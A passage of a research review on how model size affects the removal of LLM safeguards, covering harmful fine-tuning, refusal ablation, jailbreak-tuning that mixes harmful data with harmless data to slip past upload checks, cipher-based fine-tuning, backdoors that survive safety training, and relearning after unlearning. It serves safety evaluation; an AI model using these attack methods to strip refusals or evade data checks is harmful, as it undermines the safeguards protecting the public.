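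Many of the largest open models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters (the active ones). With natural logarithms, the formula gives a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, a learned score 0.17 higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter model if $N$ counts every parameter, but 0.05 lower if $N$ counts only the active ones.

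### The Gemma 2 exception

In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less of the harmful behavior than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after looking at all eight slopes, so the result is easy to overrate. Even if all eight series had the same true slope, the lowest of the eight noisy estimates would fall about 1.4 standard errors below it on average.

They corrected for this with Bayesian shrinkage, which treats the eight true slopes as draws from a normal distribution and pulls each measured slope toward the distribution's mean. If the measurement errors were independent, the corrected slope would be

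$$\hat\beta = \frac{\tau^2 b + s^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

where $b$ is the measured slope, $s^2$ its error variance, and $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ the mean and variance of the true slopes. A noisy slope moves most of the way to the mean, and a precise one hardly moves.

| Passes over the data | Slope, all 24 models | Slope, Gemma 2 after correction | Probability that Gemma 2's true slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
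| 1 | 0.037 | −0.020 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.062 | −0.047 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.056 | −0.059 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.061 | −0.051 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.063 | −0.063 | 96% |

With natural logarithms, a slope of −0.063 means the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 learns about 0.16 less than the 2-billion-parameter version. A second correction, which makes no assumption about how the true slopes are distributed, gave −0.122 after five passes, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. The two methods disagree about the first two passes, where the second method's intervals include zero, so the later passes are firmer evidence. The reversal also appeared in the political-bias data (−0.141 after five passes) but not clearly in the insecure-code data (−0.011).

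Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which they did not test. One is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. The other is that the small Gemma 2 models are unusually fragile and the large ones are ordinary, which fits the finding that Gemma 2 2B was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. If the large models are robust, part of Google's training recipe may be worth copying. If the 2B model is just weak, that one outlier may explain most of the slope, since Gemma 2 comes in only three sizes.

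Without Gemma 2, the slope is statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass, except that it is marginal for the insecure-code data after the first. Excluding Gemma 2 is appropriate only if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever made it different, and an evaluator can't know that in advance about a new series. Testing the smallest Gemma 2 would have overstated the risk from the largest, while in most of the other series, testing a small model would have understated the risk from the largest.

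### One training recipe for every size

All 24 models trained with the same settings, including a starting learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The best learning rate can depend on a model's size. If this one suited 70-billion-parameter models better than 2-billion ones, part of the slope would reflect how well the rate suited each model. Hossain and colleagues let their search choose any rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for each model and attack. Fixed settings are reasonable for studying accidents, such as a company fine-tuning on contaminated data with standard settings, but an attacker who holds the weights can keep trying until something works.

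The team also used LoRA at rank 16 for every model. For a square matrix with $d$ rows, LoRA at that rank trains $32/d$ as many parameters as full fine-tuning, or 0.78% for the 4,096-wide matrices of Llama 3 8B and 0.39% for the 8,192-wide ones of Llama 3 70B. The larger models therefore learned more even though LoRA trained fewer parameters relative to their size. Bowen and colleagues think full fine-tuning is unlikely to change the result much, but they suggest that companies with more computing power check. They also rounded every weight to 4 bits to save memory, which could weaken refusals by different amounts at different model sizes.

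A model's starting point limits its learned score, because a model that starts at 0.1 can rise by 0.9 but one that starts at 0.5 can rise by only 0.5. If the larger models in a series refused more reliably before the attack, some of the slope would come from their lower starting point.

The last feature of the design is the small amount of harmful data. To check whether the size effect depends on it, the team added an interaction term:

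$$L = a_s + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \log p + \beta_3 \log N \log p,$$

where $p$ is the harmful share. A positive $\beta_3$ means that the size effect weakens as harmful data gets scarcer. After one pass $\beta_3$ was 0.074 (p = 0.001). With natural logarithms, the slope on size was therefore about 0.10 steeper at a 2% share than at 0.5%, a large difference when the average slope was only 0.037. After five passes $\beta_3$ was 0.003 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Bowen and colleagues conclude, with caution, that the size effect does not generally depend on the harmful share. Their test only covers 25 to 100 harmful examples, though, and an open-weight attacker can use thousands.

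### Two larger models under stronger attacks

Hossain and colleagues ran a pilot of tuned attacks on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Under one attack, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 at 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. Under a second attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the smaller model.

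With natural logarithms, the slope from the 24-model study predicts increases of 0.09 for Qwen and 0.14 for Llama. The measured increases under the first attack are slightly smaller, at 0.05 and 0.10, and the second attack shows no effect of size. The comparison is loose because one team measured the change in the score and the other measured its final level.

The 8-billion-parameter scores may also come from a different procedure than the smaller models' scores. The pilot ran 30 trials, compared with 40 in the main benchmark, and its LoRA attack used far fewer harmful examples, from a different collection. Hossain and colleagues do not say whether the smaller models' scores in this comparison come from the main benchmark or from a run that matched the pilot.

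If they come from the main benchmark, the larger models were probably at a disadvantage. The difference in trials would matter little. If trial scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 40 would exceed the best of 30 by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The amount of data could matter more. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The true effect of size could then be larger than 0.05 or 0.10, though one collection may contain more effective examples than the other.

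The pilot covers only two large models, and changing the grader moved the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.09, about as much as the largest gap here. Neither team applied a defense to any model above 8 billion parameters, so these results are not direct evidence of how defenses rank in larger models.

### When size stops mattering

The two studies fit together if size affects how quickly refusals disappear but has little effect on the score that a strong attack finally reaches. Suppose that harmfulness rises toward a ceiling $C$ as the model trains on $n$ harmful examples:

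$$H(n) = C\left(1 - e^{-n/n_0}\right).$$

The constant $n_0$ is the number of examples needed to move the model 63% of the way to the ceiling. The table uses invented values: a ceiling of 0.9 for both models, and an $n_0$ of 100 for the small model and 50 for the large one.

| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
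| 400 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The gap between the models is widest at about 70 examples. With almost no harmful data neither model learns much, and with plenty both are close to the ceiling. This could explain why the size effect was weaker at low harmful shares after one pass, when the models had seen very little harmful data. It could also explain the 0.88 and 0.89 under the second attack, where the small model scored so high that the large one had little room to score higher.

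A strong attack can reach the ceiling with little harmful data, so the number of harmful examples alone does not determine where a model falls on this curve. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data that was 98% harmless and 2% harmful, with a known jailbreak prompt added to the harmful examples. Fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests that used the same jailbreak from 94% to 4%.

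The score of 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct doesn't fit this simple picture, because the smaller model's 0.83 should have been close to the same ceiling. The ceiling may rise with size, since a more capable model can write more detailed harmful answers once it stops refusing. Running a weak attack on models of several sizes would test the effect of size directly. The weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues used on Booster would suit, because the three undefended 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.39 and 0.56 after it, and an effect of size should be easiest to see in that middle range.

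Which part of the curve matters depends on the attacker. The original jailbreak-tuning attacks mixed harmful examples with harmless ones to get past the checks that companies run on uploaded data. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data in their main benchmark, because someone who has the weights doesn't face those checks. A determined attacker will probably end up near the ceiling whatever the model's size. Size is more likely to matter for careless fine-tuning, or for an attacker who has only a few examples of the behavior they want.

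The middle of the curve matters a great deal for ranking defenses. Booster's lead on Qwen3-8B appeared only against the weak attack, so it could shrink on a larger model that learns more from each harmful example. But Booster might also slow the larger model's learning more, which would cancel the effect. Settling this would require attacking a large model that has the defense.

### Sample efficiency

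Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose their refusals faster because they are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example, as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary training in 2020. If so, a larger model would pick up any new behavior faster, good or bad. The other possibility is that safety training itself is easier to remove from larger models.

To separate these explanations, they propose comparing how model size affects the learning of harmful and harmless behavior. If larger models learn a harmless behavior, such as writing limericks, faster by about the same margin, sample efficiency is enough to explain the effect. If the margin is wider for harmful answers, something about refusals makes them fragile. The political-bias data is a partial check, since a model can learn to criticize a politician without learning to stop refusing, and larger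 models did learn this faster. But the bias score runs from −1 to 1 and the harmfulness score from 0 to 1, so the two slopes can't be compared directly.

Some earlier studies that Bowen and colleagues review conflict with the idea that larger models learn everything faster. In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. When they taught the models to label negative texts as positive, the smallest model mislabeled 40% of them and the other two mislabeled nearly all. When they tried to damage the models' performance on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

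Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training was less effective at removing a planted backdoor from larger models than from smaller ones. So models that learn faster don't always lose trained behaviors faster. The backdoor may survive because ordinary safety training never includes its trigger, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains directly against refusals.

Some attacks also work only on capable models. Halawi and colleagues taught models a cipher and then fine-tuned them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. An evaluator who ranked attacks by testing them on GPT-3.5 would have placed this one near the bottom and missed a serious threat to GPT-4.

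### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that safety training in particular would be fragile because of what they call elasticity, a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model assigns probability $p$ gets a code of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more probable texts get shorter codes, and training a model to predict text also trains it to compress that text. A program that compresses several datasets at once does best by favoring the largest.

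The theorem concerns a model trained on three datasets: pretraining text $D_1$, a much smaller set of alignment data $D_2$, and a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data $D_3$. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the pretraining and the alignment data. As the new data grows, both fits get worse, and

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

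The symbol $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If a developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligned it on 100 million, $k$ would be 100,000. Fine-tuning would then damage the fit to the alignment data on the order of 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

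The theorem assumes that text follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas an attacker fine-tunes on the new data alone. The definition of $\gamma$ also has a sign problem. A higher value means a better fit under the printed formula but a worse fit under the explanation next to it, and the stated conclusion follows only from the explanation.

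The theorem does not depend on the number of parameters either. Two models of different sizes with the same pretraining and alignment data have the same $k$, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the larger one to lose its refusals faster. Elasticity would make refusals easier to train away in larger models if developers trained those models on more text without adding alignment data in proportion.

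In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets, saving three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist leaving their pretrained state. However, some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. Size made no visible difference to the gap between forward and backward loss, which averaged 0.024 for Llama-2-7B and 0.022 for Llama-2-13B.

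In the second kind of experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The undefended models in the previous section give mixed support for this. After tampering, post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their base versions, as the experiment suggests, but post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful. Post-training teaches much more than safety, so the comparison is only approximate.

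Ji and colleagues repeated this experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models lost their good behavior faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They saw the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared versions of one small model, TinyLlama, trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. More pretraining text can therefore produce the effect without any change in size, so either could be the cause when a developer trains its larger models on more text. The pattern is what one would expect if size changes the speed of an attack more than its end point. But the largest Qwen model tested had 7 billion parameters, so applying the finding to a model of 70 billion means extrapolating tenfold.

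## Do small models look safer only because they are less capable?

After an attack, larger models often score higher on harmfulness than smaller ones from the same family. They may have lost more of their refusals, which would be a failure of tamper resistance. Or they may refuse as often as the small models but write better answers when they comply, in which case the small models look safer only because they know less and write worse. The usual scores mix the two effects, but researchers have published enough detail to separate them, at least roughly.

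### Willingness and ability in one number

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the StrongREJECT score to reflect both whether a model is willing to help and whether it is able to. The grader marks each answer as a refusal or not, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for one answer is

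$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

An answer with nothing specific or convincing in it scores 0, just like a refusal. The average score over many requests is therefore $H = (1-r)\,q$, where $r$ is the share of requests the model refuses and $q$ is the average quality of the answers it gives.

Hossain and colleagues published both scores and refusal rates for some of their models. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scores 0.76 on average and refuses 12% of requests, while Qwen3-8B-Base scores 0.84 and refuses 10%. Dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives an average answer quality of about 0.86 for the small model and 0.93 for the large one. If the small model had refused only 10%, it would have scored about 0.78. So refusals account for roughly 0.02 of the 0.08 gap and weaker answers for the other 0.06.

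Qwen3-4B and its base version also score 0.76 and 0.84, but they differ more in how often they refuse (15% and 9%, section 2). If Qwen3-4B refused as rarely as its base version, it would score about 0.81, so refusals explain about two thirds of the gap. The four scores alone don't show that Qwen3-4B had kept some of its safety training, while Qwen3-0.6B-Base was mostly a weaker model. These splits are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over several attacks.

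Some small models neither refuse a request nor answer it. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after a LoRA attack. Before the attack, the 1-billion-parameter Llama base model just continued writing the user's request in nine of the ten answers. After the attack, it did this in two and never refused. Yet the automatic grader gives this model an average refusal rate of 20% over the malicious attacks, compared with 12% for the instruction-trained version. The grader may be counting some of these non-answers as refusals, though ten answers are too few to be sure.

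TamperBench's utility limit, which is relative to each model's starting ability, doesn't correct for any of this and may even lower small models' harmfulness scores. When Hossain and colleagues let attacks reduce general ability by 20% instead of 10%, harmfulness rose noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Some of the most damaging attacks on these models had reduced ability too much to count under the 10% limit.

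### An easy test for a large model

StrongREJECT is also a poor way to compare the abilities of large models, because its questions are deliberately easy. Souly and colleagues chose questions that moderately capable models can answer, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Graders can therefore check the answers, and publishing the questions reveals little. But Qwen3-8B-Base already averages 4.80 out of 5 for specificity after tampering, so a model ten or fifty times larger has almost no room to score higher.

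For the same reason, better answers probably can't explain the whole gap between Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 0.93 under the LoRA attack described in the previous section, and the 8-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.83. The smaller model's answers average about 0.95 in quality over the malicious attacks. If they were equally good under this one, it refused about 12% of requests, and a model that refused as often but answered perfectly would score only 0.88. To reach 0.93, the larger model must have refused at most 7%, so it seems to have lost more of its refusals.

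### Measuring the two parts separately

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and ability with different questions and then multiplied the results. They call the product a model's effective dangerous capability:

$$D = C \times A.$$

$C$ is the compliance rate, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The team generated 1,111 such requests with a language model: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A StrongREJECT grader judges whether the model complied. $A$ is accuracy on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To keep refusals out of $A$ altogether, the team doesn't ask the model to write an answer, and instead takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability.

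The safety gap is the difference in $D$ between the released model and the same model after someone removes its safeguards. The team measured it for five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards either by LoRA fine-tuning on only 51 harmful examples, which took 4 to 24 steps, or by refusal ablation, the no-training method called abliteration in section 1. They also fine-tuned the models on harmless data to imitate accidental removal.

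The table shows the Llama results for biology. The accuracy figures are for the fine-tuned models, which score within one percentage point of the originals at every size.

| Llama 3 size | WMDP biology accuracy | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% |
| 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 85% |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% |
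| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | not available |

Dombrowski and colleagues say compliance after removal reaches up to 95%, but their detailed results include rates of 98% to 100% for refusal ablation on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

They conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The gap is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it does not widen at every step. After fine-tuning, $D$ rises from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.64 at 70 billion, while the gap shrinks from 0.53 to 0.49. It shrinks because the released 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the dangerous biology requests. A developer could narrow the gap just by releasing a model with weaker safeguards, so $D$ after the safeguards are removed is the better measure of danger.

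Fine-tuning also made the models' ordinary answers worse. When the team had another language model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, Llama's rating fell by 22 points at 1 billion parameters, 23 at 8 billion, 13 at 70 billion and 5 at 405 billion. Refusal ablation changed the rating by two points or less at every size where the team could apply it. Small models therefore lose more answer quality from crude fine-tuning, and $D$ does not capture this loss because multiple-choice accuracy hardly changes.

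### The product at 1 billion and 405 billion parameters

For the fine-tuned Llama models, the biology figures give

$$D_{1B} = 0.58 \times 0.57 = 0.33, \qquad D_{405B} = 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68.$$

By this measure the larger model is about twice as dangerous. Willingness (compliance) and ability (accuracy) contribute about equally to the difference. The small model would score 0.49 if it matched the large model only in accuracy, and 0.46 if only in compliance.

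But each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right. If such a model complied with every request, $D$ would be 0.25, not far below the 0.33 of the 1-billion model. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, and estimates the share it knows as

$$K = \frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

$K$ is 0.43 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one. Multiplying by compliance gives 0.25 and 0.64, so the large model is 2.6 times as dangerous. Ability also matters more than before. The small model would reach 0.46 with the large model's knowledge, but only 0.34 with the large model's compliance.

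The correction makes a bigger difference in the other two subjects, where the small model is closer to guessing.

| Subject | $C \times A$, 1B | $C \times A$, 405B | Ratio | $C \times K$, 1B | $C \times K$, 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.33 | 0.68 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| Chemistry | 0.22 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 5.1 |
| Cyber | 0.21 | 0.54 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 5.4 |

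The uncorrected product understates how much danger grows with size because it counts the small model's lucky guesses as knowledge. The corrected product is closer to what we want to measure, but it is more sensitive to noise. The 1-billion-parameter model gets 40% of the chemistry questions right, only 15 points above guessing, so an error of two points would change its corrected score by about 13%. A model that can rule out one or two wrong options also does better than random guessing without knowing the answer. Neither product measures how much a given amount of knowledge would help someone cause harm, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean five times the risk.

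### How far to trust the product

The rise in compliance from 58% to 80% may partly reflect a rise in ability. Dombrowski and colleagues don't explain how they turned the StrongREJECT grader's output into a compliance rate. If they averaged the scores, $D$ counts ability twice, and a small model that willingly gives vague answers would appear to be refusing. This could explain why refusal ablation reached only 67% on the 1-billion-parameter model but 98% on the 8-billion one. It would also fit TamperBench, where refusal rates after much heavier attacks were nearly the same at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Alternatively, ablation may work less well on very small models, as it failed completely on the smallest Qwen2.5.

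Compliance and accuracy also come from different questions. A model may pick the right option on a test and still write useless instructions, in which case $D$ overstates the danger, as the team acknowledges. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For instance, they trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or math, broke the refusals with various attacks, and marked the answers to those same questions. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the questions that the model answered:

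$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

Fine-tuning caused little or no loss of capability in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, whereas one prompt-based attack removed up to 92% of a model's math accuracy. This supports the assumption behind $D$ that a model keeps its knowledge when an attacker fine-tunes away its refusals. For prompt attacks, the evidence conflicts on the effect of size. The loss was about as large at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable Claude models lost less.

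Nikolić and colleagues also tested the original Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 of WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy was 69.5% at 8 billion parameters, 79.2% at 70 billion and 82.8% at 405 billion. These figures are two to four points below the toolkit's, probably because the models had to write out their answers, but they rise similarly with size. The growth in knowledge is therefore the best-supported part of the result.

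The toolkit's result for the 405-billion-parameter model is less certain. The team's eight graphics cards couldn't hold the model at normal precision, so they rounded its weights to 8 bits and fine-tuned it with separate code that also applied LoRA to more of the layers. They couldn't make a good refusal-ablated version. Since ablation raised compliance to 98% or more in the 8- and 70-billion models, an attacker could probably get more than the 80% measured at 405 billion. If compliance were 99%, the uncorrected biology product would be 0.84 instead of 0.68.

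The study also covers only two model families, and the Llama models come from three different releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they differ in more than size. None of the models has a tamper-resistant defense, so the results show how danger grows with size in ordinary released models, but not how well any defense would limit that growth.

### What this does to a ranking

Two models can resist an attack equally well and still pose different dangers. After refusal ablation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complies with 98% of the cyberattack requests and the 70-billion-parameter one complies with all of them, so a ranking by compliance would place them almost level. But the larger model scores about 44% on WMDP's cyber questions after correction for guessing, compared with 28% for the smaller one. By this measure, an attacker would get about 1.6 times as much cyber knowledge from the larger model.

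Ranking models by their compliance after an attack can also make a weak model look the most tamper-resistant. Among the five Qwen2.5 models, the smallest has by far the lowest biology compliance after harmful fine-tuning, at 51%, compared with 79% for the next size up and 92–98% for the rest. But it complied with 74% of the same requests before the attack, so it had few safeguards to lose. The fine-tuning mostly damaged the model, since its WMDP biology accuracy also fell, from 51% to 45%.

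Comparing defenses on a single model is more reliable. If two defenses both leave the model's knowledge unchanged, $A$ is the same for both, so ordering them by $D$ gives the same result as ordering them by compliance. Differences in ability between small and large models are therefore no reason to expect the order of such defenses to change with size. They do change how much difference a defense makes. A defense that halved compliance after fine-tuning would lower the biology product by about 0.17 on the 1-billion Llama and by 0.34 on the 405-billion one.

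This breaks down when a defense damages ability, as CTRL and T-Vaccine did on the Llama models. If an undefended model has 80% compliance and 85% accuracy after an attack, $D$ is 0.68. A defense that halves compliance and one that halves accuracy both lower $D$ to 0.34. With guessing removed, the one that halves accuracy looks much safer, at 0.19 against 0.32, although its model refuses no more than the undefended one. That may be what the developer wanted if accuracy fell only on dangerous subjects. If it fell on everything, the developer has released a worse model, which a test of general ability before the attack would show.

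## Do results for removed or filtered knowledge hold in larger models?

If unlearning or data filtering has worked, an attacker has to find texts that contain the missing facts and train the model on them. This takes longer than removing refusals, and the texts may be hard to get.

Relearning, which means recovering removed knowledge by further training, could be easier in a larger model for two reasons. The model may keep more traces of a fact after unlearning, and it may learn a missing fact from fewer examples. Traces are mainly a problem for unlearning, because a model that never saw a fact has none, but fast learning weakens filtering too. Telling these effects apart requires applying both safeguards to models of several sizes and then trying relearning. Most studies of unlearning use models of a single size.

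### Unlearning at 7 and 8 billion parameters

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared two unlearning methods with a form of refusal training on one model, Zephyr-7B-β. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces near-random internal activations. NPO trains it to give the correct answers to hazardous questions a lower probability than the original model did. The refusal method, DPO, trains it to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned each version with LoRA on a handful of texts and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4% and guessing gives 25%.

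| Safeguard | Accuracy before the attack | After 5 texts on the removed subject | After 10 texts on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Five texts restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and about half of what NPO had removed. Ten texts on other subjects can't contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the models must have kept most of the knowledge. After 1,000 such texts, all three versions had recovered completely. NPO resisted the small attacks best, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

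The refusal-trained model fell between the two unlearned ones. So at this size, unlearning behaved much like refusal training, and an attacker could reverse it with a small change to the weights. If larger models lose their refusals faster, they might lose this kind of unlearning faster too. But we can't confirm that from these results or from the 16-step reversals in section 1, because Che and colleagues also used a single model, with 8 billion parameters.

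Newer methods last longer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into directions and ranked these by how much the activations vary along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variance, and relearning restored those directions first. Under simplifying assumptions, they derived the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attack of $T$ steps reverses:

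$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 2%, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 90%. Their method, called MCU, therefore removes the high-variance directions from the calculation, so that unlearning changes the others.

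To test it, they unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%, which shared little information with the rest. Any accuracy regained on that 20% therefore came mostly from knowledge the model had kept. On WMDP's biology questions, the original model scored 64.0%. RMU cut this to 26.7%, and relearning raised it to 49.8%. With MCU added to the strongest combination of earlier methods, accuracy was 22.8% before relearning and 26.4% after it.

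MCU also reduced recovery on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B compared with the same combination without it. The ranking of these two unlearning methods therefore held in three model families, which is better evidence of transfer between families than the seven refusal defenses in section 2 provided. However, this evidence comes from MCU's inventors, and all three models are about the same size. The formula does not include the number of parameters, but the spread of variance across directions could change with model size.

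The side effects of RMU were less consistent. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B-β's MMLU score by one point in the tests by Łucki and colleagues, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by almost 20 points, from 65.1 to 45.5, in the biology tests by Xiao and colleagues. The two teams used different settings and slightly different unlearning data, so the difference may not be due to the models.

### Unlearning across model sizes

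Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions and answers about some of the people in them. Because the researchers had written all the data, they could test each fact both by asking the model a question, such as where a person was born, and by giving it the start of a biography and checking whether it filled in the same fact. Unlearning used only the questions and answers.

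In larger models, unlearning suppressed answers to questions more effectively but left more of the ability to complete the biographies. An evaluator who only asked questions would therefore have judged the largest model the most thoroughly unlearned, even though it had kept the most ability to complete the biographies. The gap between the two abilities appeared with two methods that lower the probability of the correct answer. A third method, which trained the model to reply "I don't know", never reduced biography completion below 98%.

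Repetition also made facts harder to remove. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often in the training data as another. In the 20-million-parameter model, unlearning cut question accuracy below 20% for both groups, but the model still completed the repeated biographies about 20 percentage points better than the others. The pattern held at all four model sizes. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a hazardous fact will probably appear more often in their training data. Unlearning could then become harder with scale even if the number of parameters made no difference.

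Krishnan and colleagues also studied OLMo-7B, whose public training data let them count how often real facts appeared. Facts that appeared more often were harder to unlearn there too. This extends the result about repetition to a realistic model, but they tested only one model size on those facts, so it doesn't show whether the result about size also holds.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including the 7-billion-parameter model, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious people. They then made the models unlearn 10% of the material using either SimNPO, a variant of NPO, or their own method, MASC, which stops training once the words to be forgotten are no longer much more probable than the most likely alternatives.

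Before unlearning, larger models had memorized more. The score for reproducing answers to the original questions grew roughly as $N^{0.269}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the score for answering reworded questions grew roughly as $N^{0.111}$. A model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the reworded ones, until the scores approached their maximum. After unlearning, scores on the forgotten material were similar at every size, and larger models kept more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that leftover memorization is largely independent of model size.

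The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that large models stop answering questions about the forgotten material. Krishnan and colleagues found a size effect only in the biographies, which reworded questions don't test. The small models also learned the facts throughout pretraining, while the Qwen models learned them in a separate round of fine-tuning just before unlearning. Hazardous knowledge in a released model usually comes from pretraining, so the first study is the closer match on this point, despite its tiny models.

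Neither size comparison includes a relearning attack. The knowledge that survives in the biographies might help a larger model relearn quickly, but these experiments don't measure how many examples or steps an attacker would need.

### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

The filtering result in section 1, in which models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Software then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms.

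The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and deleted only those the classifier judged hazardous, or 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

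The team also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they used two stricter versions of the test. One kept only 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. Filtered models scored at chance on the second version and showed no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge.

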